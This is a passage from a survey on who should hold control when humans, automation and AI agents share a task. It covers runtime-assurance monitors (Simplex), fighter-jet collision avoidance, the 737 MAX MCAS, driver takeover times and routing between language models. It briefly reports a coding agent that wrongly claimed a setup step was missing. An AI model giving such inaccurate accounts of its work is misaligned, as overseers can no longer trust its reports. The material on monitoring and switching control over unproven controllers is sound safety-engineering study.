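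In the simulations, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. One simulated person starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. On four image datasets, the method outperformed earlier deferral methods that treat accuracy as fixed, and it also worked with fatigue patterns that were not in its training data. However, the simulated people tired in line with the method's assumptions and did not recover until the session ended. Real readers take breaks, and they may still have to attend to some of the cases they don't receive.

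An AI agent's reliability can also change during a task. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. If one error makes another more likely, an arbiter should take recent errors into account. In the paper, models that included recent errors predicted new ones better than matched models without them, both in 78 coding sessions kept out of training and in a separate set of 9,017 decisions by AI agents. The coding sessions contained only 52 errors, and the error labels were provisional.

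Yan and colleagues then built an arbiter that keeps a record of past errors that fades over time. It adjusts how readily control moves between an autonomous AI and a person working with AI help, and how much effort the person puts into checking. In synthetic experiments, it did better overall than using either arrangement throughout. Keeping the person in charge gave the best final quality but cost the most. The model assumes that the supervisor learns of errors promptly and that checking stops them from spreading, so the arbiter may switch too late when errors stay hidden.

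Another common assumption is that the new agent can take over immediately. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) had already avoided this assumption in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*. In their model, the current agent stays in control during a transfer attempt, which can fail. For example, a car that can drive itself only on well-mapped roads has to ask early enough for the driver to take over before it leaves those roads, and pull over if the driver does not respond.

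### Tests with real people

All these tests of learned switching used simulated people. In most recent studies with real people, the person or a fixed rule does the switching, so these studies are useful mainly for checking the assumptions about handovers. For example, the traded steering that George and colleagues tested switched control at a fixed torque threshold. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded 41 people in a driving simulator during the first seconds after a handover, when the risk is higher. Models that assume people are ready instantly leave out this period.

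In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), people steered a simulated telepresence robot either by pressing a button to take over from the automation or by sharing control with it. Outcomes were similar, so trading control is not always worse for the person than sharing it. *SAPS* (2026) had 14 people operate a robot arm and compared takeover with blending their commands with a trained robot policy's. On the real arm, the system arbitrated between the person and the policy 15 times a second. That rate is practical when a person gives commands continuously, but nobody could let go and take over again that often, so an arbiter that trades control would need a substantial penalty for switching.

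A learned arbiter could be trained on people's own choices about when to switch. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) used people's behaviour and the situation in a game to predict when they would change roles with an AI. The sample was small, each person switched only a few times, and the model left out changes in strategy and trust. Even an accurate prediction of when someone wants to switch would not show that switching at that moment improves the result.

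## Having a simple monitor take over from a complex controller

A learned arbiter has to find out by trial which agent does better in which situation. An arbiter can avoid this if one agent is simple enough to trust, because it then only has to switch to that agent in time. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the Simplex architecture, which works this way. A capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted controller before recovery becomes impossible. Simplex belongs to a wider family of methods that engineers call runtime assurance, because the checking happens while the system is running.

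*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but engineers have proved that a slow one always works. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot alter, add or delete any. A checker then quickly tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program gets it wrong or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, even if a person takes the program's place.

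A command to a vehicle is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore accepts any command that leaves the system in a state the simple controller can still handle, and rejects the rest. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight-control software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

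This kind of arbiter doesn't need to estimate which agent is more likely to be right, but it lets through every mistake that is still recoverable. It also needs a safe state to return to, such as a stopped car, and there is no equivalent for a radiologist's wrong reading.

### The recoverable set and the switching condition

The monitor has to check whether the system can stay safe, as well as whether it is safe now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as the states from which the simple controller can keep the system within both its safety limits and the set itself from then on.

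For a car heading towards a fixed obstacle, the simple controller is full braking. If v is the speed, b the braking deceleration and d the distance to the obstacle, the car can recover when

d ≥ v² / (2b).

At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s², this distance is 40 m. A monitor that waited for the car to reach 40 m could be too late, because it checks only at intervals and the complex controller might accelerate in between. If the interval is T and the top acceleration is a, the monitor must switch when

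d < vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b).

The first two terms give the farthest the car can travel before the next check. The last term is the stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. With a check every 0.5 seconds and a top acceleration of 2 m/s², the car may cover 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s. It would then need 44.1 m to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if a check finds the car less than about 54.4 m from the obstacle.

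The table shows how the line moves with slower checks and weaker brakes, for a car at 20 m/s with the same top acceleration.

| Time between checks | Line with 5 m/s² brakes | Line with 2.5 m/s² brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous checking | 40.0 m | 80.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 42.8 m | 83.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 54.4 m | 98.5 m |
| 1 s | 69.4 m | 117.8 m |

The monitor can fail if it overestimates the brakes. If it assumes braking of 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 2.5, a car that starts braking at 54 m will still be doing about 11 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. If the brakes also take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the car can keep accelerating meanwhile, this has the same effect as checking every 0.7 seconds, and the line moves from 54.4 to 60.3 m. The 10-metre limit in Fuchs and colleagues' driving simulations left no such margin at full speed.

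The formula assumes the worst that the complex controller could do. The basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues describe instead checks the command the controller proposes. If the command is to hold 20 m/s for the next half-second, the car will cover 10 m and then need 40 m to stop, so the switching distance is 50 m. The complex controller keeps control for longer, but the monitor depends on the car carrying out the command as predicted.

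Few systems have a safety boundary as simple as a car's. Designers can calculate a safe region in advance, but for complicated systems the region they can prove safe is often much smaller than the one that is actually safe, so the monitor intervenes too early. The monitor can instead simulate the simple controller's recovery from each new state. This works better when the surroundings change, but it takes more computing while the system runs, and the simulation gets less reliable the further ahead it predicts.

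### Handing control back

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger condition clears. Suppose the car in the example is moving at 20 m/s and is 54 m from the obstacle at one check, so the monitor brakes. Half a second later, the car is 44.6 m away and moving at 17.5 m/s. The line for that speed is 43.2 m, so the monitor returns control. If the complex controller accelerates, the car is moving at 18.5 m/s and is 35.6 m away at the next check. That is well inside the 47.5-metre line for that speed, so the monitor brakes again.

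This rapid switching, known as chatter, can wear out machinery, interrupt other equipment and make for an unpleasant ride. One remedy is a second threshold, like the two queue lengths that Rouse and colleagues used for cockpit tasks. If control returns to the complex controller only when the car is at least 5 m beyond the line, the car in the example brakes for two seconds and slows to 10 m/s. A stricter remedy is a latch, which keeps the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop or a person having looked into the problem. With a latch, the car in the example would stop 14 m short of the obstacle.

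Some designs use a filter that changes each unsafe command just enough to make it safe, instead of choosing which controller acts. This gives smoother control than switching but usually needs more computing.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot acts as the complex controller. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). On the F-16, the simple controller has one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g.

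According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it, the system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes control. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

The designers ranked three requirements from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or turn the system off. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it relies on has failed.

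To define needless interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when pulling up would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a failure to pull up is good evidence that the automation should take over. Triggering this late leaves little room for errors in the map or the predicted path. But one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, so an earlier trigger might have left them with no protection.

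In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while warnings sounded in the cockpit and the instructor called three times over the radio. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same numbers, but said "at least" 13 pilots, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The US Navy is also going to install it, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The count comes from the manufacturer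 and leaves out needless activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, there is little doubt that in a case like the one over Arizona, the aircraft would have crashed without it.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could also act against the pilots. It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. In October 2018, it put Lion Air Flight 610 into a dive that killed all 189 people on board. AIN (2019), an aviation news service, reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine main contributing factors, including MCAS's response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. They also blamed weak regulation, maintenance lapses and poor crew coordination.

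The faulty sensor was an improperly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A day before the crash, a 21-degree error had set off MCAS in the same way. The pilots on that flight did not understand what was happening because Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed, the Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports.

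In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, following four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the investigation, which again traced the loss of control to a wrong reading from one sensor. The investigation concluded that the crew could not have recovered because they had no suitable procedure or training.

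A review by the US regulator, the FAA (2022), lists three safety issues with MCAS itself: its use of a single sensor, a reset that led to repeated commands, and its authority over the aircraft's trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down. AirlineRatings reports that the redesigned MCAS uses both sensors, activates only once in response to incorrect sensor information, and has a limit on its commands.

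| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Predicted recovery path meets the terrain | Angle of attack appears too high |
| When an input is faulty | Designed not to activate | Acted on the faulty reading |
| When it stops | Once the aircraft will clear the ground | Could reset and activate again |
| What pilots knew | Trained on it, with cues on the cockpit display | Not told that it existed |

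Unlike a Simplex monitor, MCAS did not calculate whether the aircraft could still recover. But a Simplex monitor with the same inputs could fail in the same way, because its guarantee holds only if its information about the system's state is correct. Checking that a reading is physically possible may not be enough, since a reading 21 degrees too high can still be possible. Comparing two sensors would reveal the disagreement but not which sensor is wrong.

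When a sensor is in doubt, the monitor could stop intervening. This is reasonable when a competent pilot is flying, but much less so when the complex controller is an unproven program, because the monitor is then the only protection. The designer of such a system needs a third source of information or a recovery that works without the doubtful sensor.

### The ASTM standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the edition that the standards body ASTM lists as active, requires such input checks. An "input manager" must check all data for consistency before the monitor uses them, for example by comparing independent measurements with a known model of how they should behave. The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, though it lets a person be either the complex controller or the one who takes over.

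The standard defines two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers the switch, and crossing the outer one means the system has failed. The designer must leave enough room between them to cover every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and must make sure the switch itself does not cause a harmful jolt. The standard recommends, but does not require, preventing chatter and setting an acceptable rate of false alarms.

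The system may operate only where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery can deal with it. If a car's monitor works in all weather but engineers have shown that its emergency braking works only on dry roads, the protection covers only dry roads. The standard gives no general figures for the boundaries or the false-alarm rate, so meeting it depends on how well the designer justifies those choices. The standard also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex controller.

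### Learned controllers

Runtime assurance is attractive for neural networks because engineers can rarely prove that a large one is safe. The safety guarantee depends on the monitor and the simple controller, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this to deep-learning controllers in two systems, each of which needed its own switching rule. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) does not require the safe controller to do everything the learned one can. For instance, a delivery robot's safe controller might only be able to stop the robot. Stopping protects people nearby, but the robot will make few deliveries if its learned controller keeps triggering a stop.

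Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to prove that even the backup controller is safe. In designs of this kind, the backup proposes a complete path to a safe state and the monitor checks it. If the backup's next proposal fails the check, the system follows the last path that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the method is safe and tested it on simulated groups of F-16s, where neural networks avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the monitor's predictions instead of the backup, and a real aircraft may not fly exactly as predicted.

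*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) covers systems with several candidate controllers and classifies methods for setting the switching boundary by how they trade computing time against caution. Precomputed formulas are quick to apply, but some cover only the next control period. On-demand checks can expand the set of states known to be recoverable while the system runs, but they may not finish in time, so one version falls back on a stored safe plan. A designer with a small onboard computer may have to accept a monitor that takes over earlier than necessary.

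## Timing a transfer of control to or from a person

A person may be overloaded, distracted or asleep, whereas the simple controller in a Simplex system is always ready to take over. An arbiter that passes control to or from a person therefore has to judge that person's condition and allow for the time they need to respond.

### What triggers the transfer

Inagaki's classification has three kinds of trigger, each with different blind spots. The simplest is a critical event, such as an engine failure, which transfers control whenever it occurs. The Aegis naval combat system uses a small set of event-based rules. In one mode an operator still has to press the fire button, while in another the system defends the ship automatically because a person might not have time to act. An event trigger doesn't depend on how well the operator is coping, so it can take work away from someone who is doing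 well and doesn't help someone who is struggling when no event has occurred.

Measuring the person allows for these differences, but a sensitive measurement can cause control to switch far too often. In a study published in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999), Eischeid, Scerbo and Freeman had 24 students do a tracking task while software calculated an index of engagement from their brain activity. Depending on the index, the student, the computer or both did the tracking. On average, fully manual or fully automatic control lasted about 7 seconds at a time, and divided control lasted less than 4. The researchers suspected that the range of engagement assigned to divided control was too narrow. Inagaki cites another experiment, in which control of a tracking task switched every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and very short cycles disrupted performance. A wider range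 or a minimum time between switches would prevent such frequent switching, but it would also delay help for someone who suddenly needed it.

A model can act earlier by predicting overload. Kaber and Riley, for example, used worsening performance on a secondary monitoring task as a warning that the main task would soon suffer. Other models compare an operator's actions with known plans and treat actions that fit none of them as possible errors, so a pilot who improvises sensibly could appear to be making a mistake. Operators may also misunderstand a complicated model. If the condition that triggers a transfer differs slightly from the one they have in mind, control will move when they do not expect it.

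### The rejected takeoff

When an engine fails during the takeoff run, the standard rule is that the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a decision speed, V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin stopping and still stay on the runway. It is also the lowest speed from which the aircraft can continue without the failed engine and reach a height of 35 feet by the runway's end. Pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alarm, judge it, decide and act.

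According to figures Inagaki gives in the 1999 volume, pilots reject about one takeoff in 3,000, and about one in 1,000 of those rejected takeoffs ends in an overrun. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot began the stop above V1. Continuing the takeoff or stopping correctly could have prevented 80% of the overruns.

Inagaki's model compares the expected loss after an engine alarm when the pilot decides and when an automated system decides. It assumes that the alarm can be false, that the pilot needs time to respond, and that the pilot can mistake a true alarm for a false one or the reverse. A pilot who cannot tell whether the alarm is true may either trust it and treat the engine as failed, or distrust it and treat the engine as working. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation.

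The result depends on whether the pilots, the machine or both can still begin to stop the aircraft by V1. Suppose that V1 is 70 metres per second, the aircraft gains 2 metres per second every second, pilots take one to two seconds to act and the machine takes 0.2 seconds.

| Speed when the alarm sounds | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 66 m/s | Pilot and machine | Pilot |
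| 66–68 m/s | Machine and the quicker pilots | Depends on the situation |
| 68–69.6 m/s | Machine only | Depends on the situation |
| 69.6–70 m/s | Neither | Machine, which continues the takeoff |

Far below V1, a pilot has time to recognise some false alarms and avoid stopping unnecessarily. If the alarm sounds just before V1, the rule is to stop, but by the time anyone can act it is too late to stop safely. A pilot may not realise this, so the machine has the lower expected loss.

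Inagaki concludes that neither the pilot nor the machine should always have authority. In the two middle rows, the choice between them depends on how often alarms are false, how quickly pilots react and how bad each kind of error is. The machine would also have to be extremely reliable. On the figures above, an overrun happens about once in 3 million takeoffs, and preventing every avoidable one would save about one accident in 3.75 million takeoffs. A machine that caused an equally bad accident more often than that would do more harm than good.

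A simpler remedy is to change what the pilot sees. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can misjudge which applies. In the model, a "Go" message makes the pilot as good as the machine in the table's last row. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. However, Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with trading of authority.

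### Whether a person must have the final say

Charles Billings and David Woods, who studied how people work with automation, held that a person must keep final authority over it. As Inagaki summarises their principle, only the human operator may decide when and how the division of work changes.

The best argument for this is that designers cannot anticipate every event, so people are still needed to deal with the ones they miss, as O'Hara and Higgins point out. A computer may also have a software error or bad data, as MCAS did. If the computer can take control by itself, operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work. Fairness is another reason. In the talk reported by Aerospace America, Pritchett objected to a system that lets automation act without restriction while the person who supervises it remains legally responsible.

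The best argument against the principle is that people sometimes cannot exercise their authority in time. The unconscious F-16 pilot could not have approved a recovery, and Rouse's overloaded operator has no attention to spare for calling in help. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make this argument with a model of a driver who has not braked although the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. The computer must recognise the danger and notice that the driver is not braking. If it brakes automatically, its chance of preventing the accident is the product of those two probabilities. If it only gives a warning, that product is multiplied by the probability that the driver responds. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.80, automatic braking prevents 94% of these accidents and a warning prevents 75%.

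But the computer may also detect danger where there is none. Inagaki and Sheridan note that needless braking could lead to a rear-end collision, whereas a needless warning mainly risks the driver's distrust. Suppose that in 100,000 situations where the driver is not braking, 10 are dangerous, and the computer wrongly detects danger in 0.1% of the others. Braking instead of warning then prevents about two more accidents but causes 99 needless brakings. Braking is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 50 of those causes an equally bad accident.

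People also object more to some interventions than to others. In driving-simulator experiments with a computer that made no errors, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that ignored their steering when they tried to change lanes into the path of a faster car, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. As a compromise, they propose stiffening the wheel but letting a determined driver still turn it, which prevents an accident only if the driver yields to the resistance. Marcano and colleagues' system does much the same when a driver pulls out to pass.

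Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, found that people's trust in automation fell when they disagreed with it, even if it was correct.

In an experiment also in the 1999 volume, 30 students controlled a simulated heating plant in which pipes could leak or break. In one mode the computer gave only warnings and advice, while in the other it could also send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. Far fewer accidents happened when the computer could act. However, unreliable warnings led to more needless shutdowns, and Inagaki concluded that people should stay in control to avoid these. People lost less fluid than the automation when the faults were small, especially if the warnings were reliable, but the automation did better with severe faults.

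On this evidence, a person should have the final say when there is time to use it. When there is not, leaving the decision to the person means accepting whatever happens if nobody acts. This justifies letting a machine act, but only if its information is good, and MCAS shows how badly things can go when it is not.

### Letting the person, the computer or both switch

Laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews also had mixed results on whether the person or the computer should decide when to switch control. Participants usually did several tasks at once and could hand one to the automation. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they decided themselves whether to automate a tracking task. Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the switch. But Harris and colleagues found that leaving the decision to the person was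 less useful when workload could change suddenly, and that tired people were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to.

Together, these results suggest that people can choose good moments to switch if the work builds up gradually and they are alert, but that sudden demands and fatigue impair the judgment they need to ask for help. The tasks were artificial, though, so the studies cannot show at what point that judgment becomes unreliable in a cockpit or a control room.

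A designer can also let both the person and the software transfer control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested this with robots for disaster response. The operator could steer with a joypad or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. In one arrangement, only the operator could switch modes. In the other, software could switch them too, using a running measure of how well the task was going and some simple information about the context.

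With a simulated robot, letting the software as well as the operator switch control improved navigation and reduced the operator's workload. Operators also did better at a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. In the trial with a real robot, the software did not account well enough for context and sometimes competed with the operator for control.

The group's earlier research suggests why. Operators changed modes because performance had dropped, because the situation called for it, or because they preferred one mode. Software that relies mainly on performance can miss the other two reasons. For instance, if an operator slows down to inspect rubble, the software may treat this as poor driving and take over, and the operator may then take control back.

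*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) describes a later switcher that also uses the operator's state and intentions, and ranks its switching rules by how critical they are. In a simulated disaster, it led to fewer conflicts and collisions than the earlier switcher. Better information for the operator can also help. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), displays that summarised the robot's surroundings in meaningful terms helped people switch modes faster and with less mental effort.

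### How long drivers need

Some automated cars let the driver do other things until the car asks them to take over. The time budget is the time between that request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver intervened. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

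The table gives average differences between conditions within the same studies. Each of the figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of request comes from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
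| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

Drivers with more time to take over tend to use it, so a slow response may mean that the driver is checking the mirrors, and a fast one may be a panicked swerve. Some studies found that short time budgets produced quick but hazardous braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low average response time as the goal.

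Drivers would probably respond more slowly on the road than the averages suggest. Most studies tested the same people repeatedly, and practice alone saves about a second. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, distinguish being physically ready to drive from consciously controlling the car. Drivers may put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex, and the time this takes varies little between situations. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This time does depend on the situation. In one experiment in their review, young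 drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic.

Even this measure does not show that the driver understands the scene, since someone can turn the wheel 3 degrees towards a car they have not noticed. An arbiter that gives up control as soon as it detects torque on the wheel, like the one in George and colleagues' simulator, may hand control to a driver who is still working out what is happening. Watching the driver's eyes would provide better evidence, though a person can look at a hazard without understanding it.

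The slowest drivers matter more than the average. In another experiment in the review, young drivers who were reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over when there was no urgency, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 125 more than 10. These estimates may be too high for an emergency, when drivers have reason to hurry, but they also assume that all the drivers are awake.

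If a system gives every driver a very long time budget, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. This is sensible in principle, but the prediction is likely to be least reliable for unusually slow drivers, who need the buffer most.

### When the driver does not respond

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed within a lane. The car must keep driving after it issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, generally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stays in its lane if it can still detect the markings. The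 car can begin this manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, and it uses a separate emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the regulation also requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze, before the automation ends. A driver can still override the system by steering hard enough.

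At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed that later amendments allow, a car that held its speed for 10 seconds and then braked at 4 metres per second squared would travel about 525 metres before it stopped. For a planned handover, such as at the end of a mapped road, the car can issue the request early enough, but an obstacle 100 metres ahead leaves too little time, so the automation has to deal with it.

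### Settling precedence in advance

If two agents can act on the same decision, someone has to determine in advance which one prevails if they disagree. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. The pilot had accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to land without properly cancelling that setting. The autopilot treated the pilot's downward push as a disturbance and corrected for it, so the pilot pushed harder. A rule that disconnected the autopilot when the pilot pushed hard enough would have ended the conflict.

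On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed their onboard system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller did not know about the onboard systems' instructions.

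The two onboard systems had coordinated their advice, so both crews would have been safe if they had followed it. They would probably also have been safe if both had followed the controller, because the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Instead, one crew followed the onboard system and the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules on the onboard system were incomplete and partly contradictory, which left the Tupolev's crew to choose between two opposite orders less than a minute before the collision.

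The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made it explicit that pilots must follow the onboard system's advice even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Inagaki notes that the system sometimes gives unnecessary advice, but a needless climb usually does little harm. A crew that manoeuvres against the advice, even for a good reason, removes the separation that the other crew is relying on.

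## Routing requests between two language models

An arbiter between two language models avoids most of the problems of handing control to a person, because a model doesn't get tired or need time to take over. Usually one model is cheap and the other is stronger but expensive, and the aim is to get close to the stronger model's accuracy at a much lower cost. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys the two main designs, routers and cascades.

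### How a router chooses

A router picks a model before either has answered:

1. It converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests have similar numbers.
2. It estimates the probability that the strong model would give a better answer than the cheap one.
3. It compares this probability with a threshold.
4. It sends the request to the strong model if the probability is above the threshold, and otherwise to the cheap model.

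The designer can use past requests to set a threshold so that the strong model receives only as many requests as the budget allows, just as a designer would for a person with limited time.

RouteLLM (Ong and colleagues, 2025) was an influential early router. According to Moslem and Kelleher, it learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Adding comparisons made by a language model improved the router substantially. Ong and colleagues tried four ways of predicting which model would win, including a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. Another of the four, matrix factorisation, learns a short list of numbers for each model and predicts a winner from how these match the request. It was among the most accurate and the cheapest to run.

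Votes are plentiful but an imperfect measure of answer quality, because people may prefer the strong model's answer for its style when both answers are correct. A router trained on such votes would use the more expensive strong model unnecessarily. Meta-Router, another method in the survey, combines a few reliable quality labels with many votes and corrects for the bias in the votes.

### How a cascade chooses

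A cascade uses the cheap model's answer as evidence:

1. The cheap model answers the request.
2. A scorer rates the answer.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the cascade returns the answer.
4. Otherwise, the strong model answers the request, and the cascade returns that answer instead.

FrugalGPT (Chen and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for model cascades. It learns both the order in which to try the models and the scorers that determine when to stop, according to *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Later cascades differ mainly in how they score the answer. In AutoMix, the small model checks its own answer after seeing a few examples of such checks, and a separate rule that allows for unreliable checks determines whether to escalate. Mixture-of-Thoughts has the cheap model reason through the problem several times and escalates if the answers are inconsistent.

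### The cost of each design

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 per request and is right 70% of the time, a strong model costs 10 and is right 90% of the time, and the arbiter sends 40% of requests to the strong model. A router calls only one model per request, so the average cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. A cascade always calls the cheap model first, so its average cost is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.

If the cheap model keeps 60% of requests and gets 90% of them right, and the strong model gets 80% of the rest right, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%.

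| Arrangement | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 1 | 70% |
| Random 40% to the strong model | 4.6 | 78% |
| Router, 40% to the strong model | 4.6 | 86% |
| Cascade, 40% to the strong model | 5 | 86% |
| Strong model alone | 10 | 90% |

The router should be compared with the random row, because sending some requests to a cheaper model saves money even if they are chosen at random. This router is eight points more accurate than random routing.

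Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Measured in units of the cost of one cheap answer, the router saves 5.4 per request compared with the strong model alone but makes four more errors per 100 requests, so it saves 135 for each extra error. Compared with the cheap model alone, it spends 22.5 for each error it prevents. If a cheap answer costs a tenth of a cent, the router is the best of the three choices only when an error costs between about 2 and 14 cents. Moving the threshold would widen that range, but using the strong model for everything is better when errors are very expensive.

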